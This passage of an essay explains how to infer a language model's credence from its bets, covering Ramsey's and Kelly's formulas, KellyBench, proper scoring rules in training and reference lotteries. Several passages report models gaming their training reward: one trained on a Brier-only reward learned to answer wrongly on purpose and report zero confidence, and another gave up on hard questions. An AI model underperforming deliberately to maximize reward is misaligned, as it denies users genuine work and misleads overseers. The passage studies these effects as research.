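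In the Vienna example, the model accepts a quarter of the offers at 1 to 1 and three quarters at 2 to 1, so the halfway point lies somewhere between. To locate it, the experimenter can fit an S-shaped curve to all four counts:

share accepted = 1 / (1 + (*h* / *b*)ᵏ).

Here *b* is the odds on offer, *h* is the halfway point, where the fraction is 1/2, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. A computer search finds that the observed counts are most probable when *h* = 1.41 and *k* = 2.9. The curve then predicts 0.9, 5.3, 14.7 and 19.1 acceptances, close to the observed 1, 5, 15 and 19. Using the halfway point as *b*\* in Ramsey's formula gives 1/(1 + 1.41), or 0.41. With only 80 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.47.

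The fitted curve also shows how unreliable the lowest accepted odds are, since they can change even when the model does not. The curve predicts that the model will accept a bet at 0.5 to 1 about 4.5 per cent of the time. If the experimenter reran the whole test, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the model would accept no bets at those odds, in which case the implied credence would probably drop from 0.67 to 0.50. If the experimenter instead added 200 offers at 0.25 to 1, there would be a 70 per cent chance that the model would accept at least one, which would raise the implied credence to 0.80.

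Another advantage of the halfway point is that changing the temperature doesn't move it. Temperature and cut-offs change how often a model gives its most likely answer, which is why counting answers was a doubtful measure of confidence. But if "accept" and "decline" have the same score, they are equally likely at any temperature, so raising the temperature only flattens the curve around that point. This holds exactly only for a model that answers immediately in a single word, because a model that reasons first may reason differently at a different temperature.

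The steepness of the curve measures how consistent the model is, not how confident it is. A perfectly consistent agent with a credence of 0.41 would decline every bet below 1.44 to 1 and accept every bet above it. Smolin and Wilder fitted similar curves, but with the model's estimated belief on the horizontal axis instead of the odds. Weaker models produced shallow, noisy curves, while the strongest models produced curves closer to a step. An experimenter needs many more offers to find the halfway point of a shallow curve.

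Reading the halfway point as indifference requires an assumption that *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) states, which is that a person choosing repeatedly between two actions chooses the one with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and chooses each equally often if indifferent. A habit of saying yes would break this rule. If the model in the example accepted a fifth of all offers regardless of the terms and treated the rest as before, its halfway point would fall to 1.19 to 1, and the implied credence would rise from 0.41 to 0.46.

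An experimenter can detect such a habit by also offering bets against the claim. The same model would have an implied credence of 0.63 that the weather service did not record a millimetre of rain, so the two credences would add up to 1.09 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.63 from 1 gives 0.37 for the claim itself, and averaging this with the original 0.46 returns the estimate to about 0.41. The correction works here because the habit is equally strong on both sides, which an experimenter would have to check in a real model.

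### Letting the model name its own odds

Measuring one credence with four odds, 20 repetitions and two sides takes 160 conversations. Asking the model what odds it considers fair would be much quicker. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tried this with three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, and Mistral Large 2. They released the study in December 2024, and its results cover only that generation of models.

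The models answered 187 yes-or-no questions about causes, such as whether a nurse's carelessness caused a patient's death, and then had to offer fair odds that their answer was correct. The prompt warned that a person could either bet a dollar at those odds or force the model to bet a dollar against them. This resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer. If it names odds that would be fair at 0.6, it has an expected loss when the person bets on the answer, and if it names odds that would be fair at 0.9, it has an expected loss when the person bets against the answer. To avoid an expected loss, a model should therefore name the odds that match its credence.

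The three models interpreted the word "odds" differently. GPT-4o gave 1 to 1 on 55 per cent of the questions and a mix of higher and lower odds on the rest. GPT-4-turbo gave 1 to 1 on 22 per cent and lower odds on the rest. Mistral almost always gave odds above 1 to 1. When Pawitan and Holmes replaced the prompt with a shorter request for fair odds, GPT-4o gave 1 to 1 on 81 per cent of the questions.

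Odds of 1 to 1 imply a credence of 0.5, so on a yes-or-no question GPT-4o was in effect giving its answer an even chance of being right. But it was right about 68 per cent of the time, and after offering even odds it kept 96 per cent of its answers when asked to think again. Pawitan and Holmes concluded that it seemed to misunderstand betting odds, though they thought their instruction to keep answers brief might also have contributed.

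A model could confuse two meanings of "4 to 1". In Ramsey's formula, it gives a credence of 20 per cent, but people also say it of something that is four times as likely to happen as not, which means 80 per cent. Pawitan and Holmes therefore replaced every figure below 1 with its reciprocal, so that 0.25 became 4. This puts the models on one scale, but it assumes that no model ever rated its own answer as improbable. After the conversion, higher odds went with more accurate answers only for GPT-4o, which was right 87 per cent of the time when its odds were above 2 and 65 per cent otherwise. For the other two models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

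Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with the word "odds". Either way, an experimenter can avoid the word by stating how many points the model would win and lose, as in the second step of the procedure.

Even with clear wording, the two methods may disagree. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people weigh a gamble differently when they price it than when they choose between gambles. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the gamble's other features. Choosing offers no such starting point, so the amount to win has less influence. If language models have picked up this habit from human writing, the odds they name will differ from the odds they accept.

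### Reading a credence from the size of a stake

A model's answer to a single yes-or-no bet gives only an upper or lower bound on its credence. Letting the model choose how much to stake could reveal more, since a more confident bettor should stake more. But to infer a credence from the stake, the experimenter has to know the rule the model uses to choose it.

The best-known rule comes from a 1956 paper by John Kelly. It tells a bettor to maximise the expected logarithm of their funds, which makes the funds grow fastest over a long series of bets. The logarithm is the one Bernoulli had proposed for the value of a fortune. Suppose a bettor with credence *c* stakes a share *f* of their funds at odds of *b* to 1. A win multiplies the funds by 1 + *fb*, and a loss multiplies them by 1 − *f*. The expected logarithm of this multiplier is

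*c* × ln(1 + *fb*) + (1 − *c*) × ln(1 − *f*).

At the best stake, a slightly larger bet would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives

*cb* / (1 + *fb*) = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*).

Multiplying out and simplifying leaves *cb* = 1 − *c* + *fb*. Moving both terms with *c* to the left gives *c* × (*b* + 1) = *fb* + 1, and so

*c* = (*fb* + 1) / (*b* + 1).

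If a bettor who follows Kelly's rule stakes a tenth of their funds at 2 to 1, their credence is (0.1 × 2 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.40. For a stake of zero at odds of *b* to 1, the formula becomes 1/(*b* + 1), which is Ramsey's formula. The two formulas agree because a bettor at their lowest acceptable odds expects to gain nothing and has no reason to stake anything.

Kelly's formula gives the wrong credence for bettors who don't follow Kelly's rule. With a credence of 0.6 and even odds, the rule prescribes a stake of 20 per cent. A cautious bettor who stakes half as much would appear to have a credence of 0.55. A bettor who wants the highest expected number of points should stake everything, and would appear to be certain. The accept-or-decline procedure tells the model to bet this way when it says that every point counts the same, so Kelly's formula fails under the instruction that Ramsey's formula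 needs.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (December 2025), Todasco let models choose their stakes in a fictional currency called LLMCoin. Six language models first answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted which of the six had answered each question correctly. The predictors worked in four rounds of 25 questions and saw the results after each round. They only made predictions in half of the runs, while in the other half they started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

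The models were right 81.5 per cent of the time when they bet and 79.1 per cent when they did not. Todasco had only nine runs of each kind, and a difference at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time even if betting had no effect. The prompts differed in more than the coins, since one addressed the model as a careful forecaster and the other as an expert gambler hoping to earn a lot of LLMCoin.

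Stake size was the more informative result:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes went with better predictions, but Kelly's formula cannot turn these stakes into credences. At even odds, the formula gives a credence of (1 + *f*)/2, where *f* is the fraction of funds staked. A stake of 40,000 out of a million therefore implies a credence of 0.52, but the models were right on almost 99 per cent of bets that size or larger. The formula fails because it assumes one bet at a time, whereas the models placed 150 bets in each round from the same funds. The average bet could not exceed 1/150 of those funds, however confident a model was.

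Part of the pattern probably reflects timing. The models' funds had grown from one million to an average of 4.3 million coins by the start of the last round, so they could place larger bets later. Their accuracy in the betting runs also rose, from 75 per cent in the first round to 87 per cent in the last, so some large bets would have done well just because the models placed them late. But the last round's average of 87 per cent is still well short of 98.8, so the stakes must have carried some information about individual predictions.

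In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on each of its 150 first-round predictions and got 70 per cent of them right. Applying Kelly's formula to those stakes would give a credence of 0.50 for every prediction, but Qwen was more likely saving its coins until it had seen some results.

### A season of football bets

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave language models a much longer betting task. The models received decades of football data and a computer for writing forecasting programs. They then bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds, with a starting fund that the study scales to £100,000. Grady and colleagues told them to grow the fund as much as possible over the long run and scored them by the change in its logarithm, the quantity in Kelly's rule.

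Five models, current in early 2026, each played the season five times. All five lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 7.9 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 11.2 per cent. Kimi K2.5 did worst, with an average loss of 89.6 per cent. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

Poor forecasting was the main cause, according to Grady and colleagues. On the matches the models bet on, their probabilities were less accurate than those implied by the bookmakers' odds. The odds also included a margin of about 5.3 per cent for the bookmaker. A bettor who agreed exactly with the bookmakers' probabilities would therefore lose about 5 per cent of everything staked. Even without the margin, a good forecaster would lose to a better one. Under Kelly's rule and fair odds, a bettor's expected growth is

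*D*(truth, market) − *D*(truth, bettor),

where *D* measures how far a set of probabilities is from the true ones. Only a bettor who is closer to the truth than the market can expect to profit.

The models also made separate errors in setting stakes. In nine of the 25 runs, they used neither Kelly's rule nor any other principled method. In seven, they wrote code for Kelly's rule but never used it when placing bets. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000 on Burnley against Luton, which was 98 per cent of its remaining funds. Inferring a credence from that stake with Kelly's formula would give a value above 0.98, whatever the odds were.

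A season's profit therefore depends on both forecasting and staking, and on a good deal of luck. A human specialist who took on the same task made 5.1 per cent on 39 bets, but the strategy had a 38 per cent chance of losing money according to the specialist's own probabilities. Conventional statistical models show a similar gap between accuracy and profit. In *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026), one of the least accurate models earned the highest betting returns. Another model made a profit but would have made a loss without its six best matches out of 280.

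Even a perfect record of the bets would not reveal the language models' own credences, because Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a forecasting program and ignore their intuitions. The season was over when developers trained the models, so some models might have memorized the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but it still followed its program's recommendation.

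## What a stake is worth to an AI system

The £100,000 fund in KellyBench and Todasco's LLMCoin were numbers in a program, and no model could spend them. Ramsey's formula works only if the agent wants what it stands to win and wants to keep what it stands to lose. Let *G* be the utility an agent would gain by winning a bet, and *L* the utility it would give up by losing. At the lowest acceptable odds, *c* × *G* = (1 − *c*) × *L*, and so

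*c* = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If every point is worth the same to the agent, *G* is *b*\* times as large as *L*, and the formula becomes 1/(1 + *b*\*). The agent does not have to care much about points, because the experimenter only needs to know the ratio of *G* to *L*. But if the agent does not care about points at all, both are zero, and the equation holds for every credence. The formula still produces a number from the agent's answers, even though those answers then depend on something other than points.

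An agent can also care about points in a way the experimenter has not allowed for. Suppose an agent owns 100 points, values them by Bernoulli's logarithmic rule and has a credence of 0.8 in a claim. If a bet puts a share *f* of its points at risk, its lowest acceptable odds satisfy

0.8 × ln(1 + *fb*\*) + 0.2 × ln(1 − *f*) = 0.

| Points at risk, out of 100 | Lowest acceptable odds | Implied credence |
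|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.38 to 1 | 73% |
| 90 | 0.86 to 1 | 54% |
| 99 | 2.18 to 1 | 31% |

The agent's credence is 0.8 in every row, but an experimenter who put 99 of its points at risk would conclude that it thought the claim was probably false.

### Models without wealth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that betting cannot reveal what a language model believes. An experimenter can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. A model cannot receive the dollar, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money even if it had a bank account. They also think it unclear whether models have preferences at all. They therefore propose looking for beliefs in the network's internal states, specifically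 states that track whether a sentence is true and that the model uses to produce its output.

Their description of how models behave is out of date, since models now carry out tasks as long as the football season in KellyBench. The objection still holds, though, because a model can finish a long task without wanting anything.

An AI system cannot receive money, but the harder problem is finding a stake that it values in known proportions. A fund manager who invests a client's savings uses her own opinion of the market, though she will never own the profits. An experimenter could similarly promise to donate a model's winnings to a charity. The model would then have to believe the promise and care about the charity, and the experimenter would still not know whether a second hundred euros mattered as much to it as the first.

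### Points as an instructed goal

One reply is to tell the model to get as many points as possible and to count every point the same, as the betting procedure does. The experimenter then only needs the model to use its own credence to pursue this goal, as the fund manager pursues her client's goal.

Smolin and Wilder tested how closely models follow such instructions. They offered bets that could win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points or lose one. An agent that maximises expected points should accept these bets when its probability of winning is above 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent respectively. Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability at which each model began to accept. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose results they plot, came closest to the correct thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt presented the choice as a bet than when it presented the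 same choice as a rule or as penalties for two kinds of error. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the difference.

An instruction about values may change a model's decisions less when the model already has a way of weighing the outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* using four diagnostic problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers they estimated the penalties that best explained the model's decisions.

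Suppose a model rules out the condition below a probability of 12.5 per cent, diagnoses it above 50 per cent and defers in between. Let the loss from a false alarm be 1. At 50 per cent, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.5, and the model switches between deferring and diagnosing there, so deferring must also have a loss of 0.5. At 12.5 per cent, ruling out the condition must have the same expected loss, so the loss from a missed case is 0.5/0.125, or 4. Real decisions are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for random variation.

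Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The costs they inferred from the models' decisions correctly accounted for 61 to 82 per cent of each model's decisions. The models' own general descriptions of their costs accounted for only 24 to 58 per cent. The inferred costs had the advantage of being fitted to the decisions, but the gap is large enough that asking a model what it values looks like a poor substitute for observing its choices.

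Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The models' costs usually moved in the instructed direction, but often stopped short of the target or went past it, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort was the most likely to end up near the target, and DeepSeek R1 the most likely to move away from it. These results are milder and more varied than the summary Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which describes a tendency of models to revert to their own preferences.

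Partial obedience of this kind would distort the credence inferred from a bet. Suppose a model weighs losing a point three times as heavily as winning one. If its credence is 80 per cent, its lowest acceptable odds are 0.75 to 1, which imply a credence of 57 per cent. If an instruction to weigh all points equally moves the model halfway to equal weighting (on the logarithmic scale that Yamin and colleagues use), it will weigh losses 1.73 times as heavily as gains. The implied credence rises to 70 per cent, which is still too low. A model may adopt the values it is given more easily for points in a game than for medical errors, since people have written a great deal about how doctors should weigh their mistakes and very little about what a point is worth.

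Estimating how a model weighs gains and losses, then correcting its bets for those weights, is circular because the estimate depends on the model's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues used the model's stated probabilities as its beliefs. A model that accepts a bet at 0.25 to 1, but at no lower odds, may have a credence of 0.8 and weigh gains and losses equally. It may equally well have a credence of 0.6 and give a lost point three eighths the weight of a won one, since 0.6 × 0.25 equals 0.4 × 0.375. If the model states 0.8, using that figure in the calculation assumes the first explanation without testing it.

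Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10 per cent in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent. But random errors largely cancel out over many patients, so this check does not cover a model that consistently overstates its credence. They also found that mentioning costs can change the stated probability, much as Ramsey worried that offering a bet might alter the opinion it was meant to measure. Repeated answers to the question without costs typically differed by about 0.1, while adding costs moved Llama's answers by 0.22 and DeepSeek's by 0.16.

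### Paying for an honest probability

An experimenter can ask for a probability instead of offering a series of bets, and pay according to whether the claim is true. A proper scoring rule sets the payment so that its expected value is highest when the reported probability equals the reporter's credence. The best-known rule is based on the Brier score. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a person who reports *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false.

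For a person with credence *c*, the expected payment is

*c* × [1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *c*) × [1 − *x*²].

Multiplying out gives 1 − *c* + 2*cx* − *x*², which is the same as

1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*x* − *c*)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when *x* = *c* and reduces the expected payment otherwise. If Anna's credence that the library is open is 0.8, she expects 84 cents from reporting 0.8, 80 cents from reporting 1 and 75 cents from reporting 0.5.

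To use the rule, we still need to know how the subject values the payments. Someone who values money by its square root would do best to report about 0.74 when their credence is 0.8, because a lower report evens out the two payments. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection also applies to paying a model in imaginary dollars. Sun and colleagues include the Brier payments in their prompt, but they also tell the model that reporting its true subjective probability will give it the highest expected score. A model that ignored the score could still follow that hint as an instruction.

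### Reward during training

A stronger reply to Herrmann and Levinstein uses the reward in reinforcement learning. In this training, a program gives each of the model's answers a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers choose the reward, and the algorithm is designed to maximize its average, so every unit of reward counts the same.

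*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats stating confidence as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, answered a trivia question and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was ln *x* for a correct answer and ln(1 − *x*) for a wrong one, where *x* is the confidence divided by 10, with a small adjustment to avoid the logarithm of zero. This rule is also proper. If the chance of a correct answer is *c*, the expected reward is highest at *x* = *c*, where *c*/*x* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *x*).

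Before training, the model mostly gave a confidence of 8 or higher, although only 63 per cent of its answers were correct. After training, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 35 percentage points to 2, while its accuracy stayed the same. The gap fell from 45 points to 11 on medical exam questions that the model had not trained on, but was 28 points before training and 29 after on everyday common-sense questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried the method only on models with three to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

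They fixed each answer before rewarding the confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters. Suppose the training also shapes the answer, and the reward is −(1 − *x*)² for a correct answer and −*x*² for a wrong one, where *x* is the reported confidence. A model with a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly has an expected reward of at most −0.24 if it tries. If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest reward available. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on this reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

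Adding a point for every correct answer solves this problem. Tan and colleagues credit the combination to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues. The expected reward for an honest report is then *c*², or 0.36 in the example, so trying has a higher expected reward than failing on purpose. With this reward, Qwen was roughly as accurate as when Tan and colleagues rewarded it only for correct answers.

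If the Brier part of the reward counts double, the expected reward is *c*(2*c* − 1), which is negative whenever *c*, the chance of success, is below a half. On a set of reading questions with some of the sources removed, Qwen's accuracy with this reward was 53 per cent on easy questions and 10 per cent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 per cent when only correctness counted. It had apparently learned to give up where it was likely to fail, and sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. It gave up almost entirely on one set of mathematics questions, but on another the double weight made little difference.

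The balanced reward is equivalent to a bundle of Ramsey's bets. Suppose tickets that pay one point if the answer is correct are on sale at every price from 0 to 1, and a model reporting *x* buys all those priced below *x*. Its total profit over these prices is *x* − *x*²/2 if the answer is correct and −*x*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling both amounts gives 1 − (1 − *x*)² and −*x*², which are the two rewards. Reporting 0.8 therefore amounts to accepting every bet at odds of 0.25 to 1 or higher. Tan and colleagues prove that many other bundles of such bets also reward an honest report.

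### A credence or a habit of reporting

A scoring rule works differently in training than when someone pays Anna for a forecast. Anna calculates the expected payment with her own credence, but the training algorithm rewards the model according to how its answers turn out. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a large group of answers, but only 60 per cent of them are correct. Calculated with the model's credence, the expected Brier payment is 0.91 if it reports 0.9 and 0.82 if it reports 0.6. In practice the average payments are 0.67 and 0.76, so training pushes the report towards 0.6. The model's credence may fall along with the report, or the model may keep its credence and learn to write a lower number.

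The shape of the reward also affects the report. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards that are all highest for an honest report but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees. Models trained on rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to become more overconfident. If training only taught a model to state a credence it already had, the choice among these rewards should make no difference.

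Training also made the model's reported confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing. It rose from 0.59 to 0.86 on trivia, from 0.51 to 0.66 on the medical questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on the common-sense questions. Lowering every confidence level by the same amount would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it would not improve this separation. The trained model was therefore using information about individual answers, even on the common-sense questions, where the gap had not narrowed.

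A better test is whether the model's other choices change with its reports. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on weather forecasts, clinical notes and tables of data for which they knew the correct probabilities. They rewarded one version of the model for reporting probabilities close to the correct ones. Its reports improved on all three tasks. Its decisions improved much less than its reports when it made them in a separate conversation, but more when it could see its report while deciding. They rewarded another version only for good decisions, and its decisions improved while its reports barely did. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern.

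If training had corrected a single credence behind both reports and decisions, improving one should have improved the other. Training these small models on reports seems to have improved mainly their reports. Training them on both together improved both, even in separate conversations. An experimenter who wants to treat a trained report as a credence should therefore check it against bets not used in training.

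### Two gambles with the same prize

Some tests avoid the problem of utility by assuming very little about it. One check in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) is whether a model is more likely to act when its stated probability is higher, which should hold for a wide range of utilities. This check can expose a bad measure of credence, but it can't determine the scale. If a model's stated probabilities pass, their squares also pass, even though squaring turns 0.8 into 0.64.

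A reference lottery supplies the scale. The experimenter offers the model a choice between two gambles with the same prize:

- 100 points if the weather service recorded at least a millimetre of rain in Vienna on 3 May 2019
- 100 points if a ticket drawn at random from 100 has a number from 1 to 40

Let *q* be the chance of winning the lottery, here 0.4. Let *u* be the utility of winning the points and *v* the utility of not winning them. The first gamble is better than the second by

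(*c* − *q*) × (*u* − *v*).

As long as the model prefers winning to not winning, the sign of this expression depends only on whether *c* is greater than *q*. This is true whether the prize is one point or a million, and whatever the shape of the model's utility curve. By varying the number of winning tickets, the experimenter can find the point at which the model chooses each gamble half the time. The implied credence is the chance of winning the lottery at that point.

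The method also works for agents that dislike risk in a way that no utility curve can capture. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) gives the example of Bob, who values every dollar equally. Bob knows that a coin is fair but will pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Ramsey's method would assign him a credence of 0.1 in heads, although his actual credence is 0.5.

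Many people have preferences that expected utility theory cannot explain. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 times the utility of one million to be greater than 0.10 times the utility of five million, and the second requires it to be less.

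Neth uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent replaces the probability of the better outcome, *c*, with a weight, *r*(*c*). The weight need not equal the probability, and for Bob *r*(0.5) is 0.1. A choice between a bet and a guaranteed amount reveals only this weight. In a reference lottery, the agent compares *r*(*c*) with *r*(*q*), where *q* is the lottery's chance of winning. Because the weight always rises with the probability, the two are equal only when *c* = *q*. Bob is therefore indifferent between winning a dollar if the coin lands heads and winning a dollar if one of tickets 1 to 50 is drawn.

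Neth also shows how to correct ordinary bets. Suppose an agent pays at most 64 cents for a lottery ticket that has an 80 per cent chance of winning a dollar. If it also pays at most 64 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if it rains in Vienna, its credence in rain is 0.8. Repeating this for other chances gives a table for converting prices into credences. Unlike the direct comparison of two gambles, this correction requires the experimenter to already know the agent's utilities.

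Both procedures assume that the agent thinks the lottery is fair. Neth's test for this is to move the prize from one ticket to another and check that the agent is indifferent. A language model might favour low numbers, so an experimenter could replace winning tickets 1 to 40 with tickets 61 to 100. An agent may also prefer the lottery because its chances are known, which is called ambiguity aversion. If this makes a model with a credence of 0.8 in rain switch to the lottery at 70 winning tickets, the method returns 0.7.

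### Refusals and claims that matter to the model

A reference lottery does not help if the model refuses both gambles, for instance by replying that it does not take part in betting. An experimenter should count such replies separately from declined offers. Suppose a model accepts a bet 9 times out of 20, declines it 3 times and refuses to gamble 8 times. It accepted 75 per cent of the offers it considered but only 45 per cent of all offers, so whether it accepted more than half depends on whether the refusals are counted.

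Yamin and colleagues had a similar problem with deferrals. In some settings, the models deferred on almost every patient, which revealed very little about how probable they thought the disease was. The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one that the same model had given in another conversation. An experimenter measuring credences cannot use that remedy, because it supplies the number to be measured. It may work better to remove the option to decline and describe the choice in terms of errors instead of bets.

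A milder reluctance to gamble can distort the odds without producing a refusal. Suppose taking any bet bothers a model as much as losing 0.4 points. With a credence of 0.8 and one point at risk, it needs odds of (0.2 + 0.4)/0.8, or 0.75 to 1, and appears to have a credence of 57 per cent. With 100 points at risk, the same reluctance barely matters, and the implied credence is 79.7 per cent. An experimenter can easily try both stakes because the points are imaginary. If larger stakes raise the implied credence, the model probably dislikes betting itself. If they lower it, each additional point is probably worth less to the model, as in the table at the start of this section.

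The truth of some claims would change how much the prize is worth to the model. Suppose a model cares half as much about points if its developer is going to replace it within a year. If its credence in being replaced is 80 per cent, the lowest odds it will accept are 0.5 to 1, and the formula gives a credence of only 67 per cent. The reference lottery also gives 67 per cent, because the ticket on replacement pays only when points are worth less to the model, while the lottery can also pay when they are worth more. If points meant nothing to the model after its replacement, it would have no reason to accept the bet at any odds, however certain it was of being replaced. Ramsey's solution was to treat "points and replacement" as a single outcome with its own utility, which an experimenter would then have to measure.

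Claims about a model's own conduct raise a further problem, because the model can make them true or false. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the claim was that the model's answer was correct, and the model earned its reward by making sure the answer was wrong. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this by settling the answer before asking about it. An experimenter cannot do that with a claim about the future, such as that the model will decline its next request. If the model had bet on that claim, it could win by declining.

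## Whether models' bets match their stated probabilities

If a model's stated probability is its credence and it values every point equally, it should accept bets that are favorable at that probability and decline those that are unfavorable. Between November 2025 and September 2026, several groups tested whether models do this. The early experiments found large mismatches. The most detailed of the later ones found close agreement, but only in the strongest models.

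*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, from December 2025, found that every model tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks. Overconfidence alone does not create a mismatch between a model's bets and its stated probabilities, because an overconfident model may still be acting on exactly the probability it states.

### Bets against a market price

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared bets with stated probabilities in seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence either by asking for a number or by comparing the token probabilities of "T" and "F".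 In another prompt, they gave the model $100, showed it the site's probability as a market price, and required it to bet.

On the revenue question, the price of Yes was 0.454, so a bet on Yes paid about 1.2 to 1 and a bet on No about 0.83 to 1. A model with a credence of 0.7 in Yes should bet on Yes. If its instructions are to maximise expected money, it should stake the whole $100. If they are to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, Kelly's rule gives a stake of (0.7 − 0.454)/(1 − 0.454) of the $100, or about $45.

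Pal and colleagues first tested the models on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. Six of the seven models always picked the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got every stake exactly right. On the Metaculus questions, no model picked the side favoured by its own stated confidence in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models often picked the opposite side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic payoffs, most models' stakes were further from the ideal than a stake of zero would have been.

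The betting prompt included the market price, but the confidence prompt did not. A sensible forecaster would treat the price as evidence, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models shown market data give probabilities close to the market's. Moving towards the market price can explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side. If the model with a credence of 0.7 moves halfway to the market price of 0.454, its credence becomes 0.577. It should still bet on Yes, but its Kelly stake falls to about $23.

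Chance explains some of the reversals. The model had to form its own estimate before betting, and a fresh estimate may fall on the other side of the price. However, a model that chose sides at random would still match its stated confidence about half the time, so a match rate below half needs a systematic cause. The models also mostly picked the same side under both payoff rules. One possible cause is that some models copied the direction of the worked example in the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues print, in which the bettor puts $18.30 on Yes.

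Two further tests used choices that do not look like bets. In one, models answering 400 trivia questions could call a reliable search tool instead of answering. Pal and colleagues expected a model to search less often as its confidence rose, but did not assume that any particular level of doubt justifies a search. They scored this from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfectly steady fall. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were close to zero. In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was more likely to defend the answers it was confident in, with a score of 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44.

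Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the tests, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on seven models or fewer. To explain this, Pal and colleagues suggest that the usual measures of confidence may miss the belief that guides a model's actions, or that the model may have no fixed belief guiding them. They suspect that both are partly true.

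### A penalty is a bet at fixed odds

Exams that deduct points for wrong answers give a simpler test, because the prompt contains no market price. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes such an exam, RiskEval, given to ten models in January 2026. A correct answer won one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and writing "ABSTAIN" scored zero. The prompt included the penalty and a request for the model's confidence.

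Answering means risking λ points to win one, which is a bet at odds of 1/λ to 1. By Ramsey's formula, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least

1 / (1 + 1/λ) = λ / (1 + λ).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Equivalent odds | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 91% |
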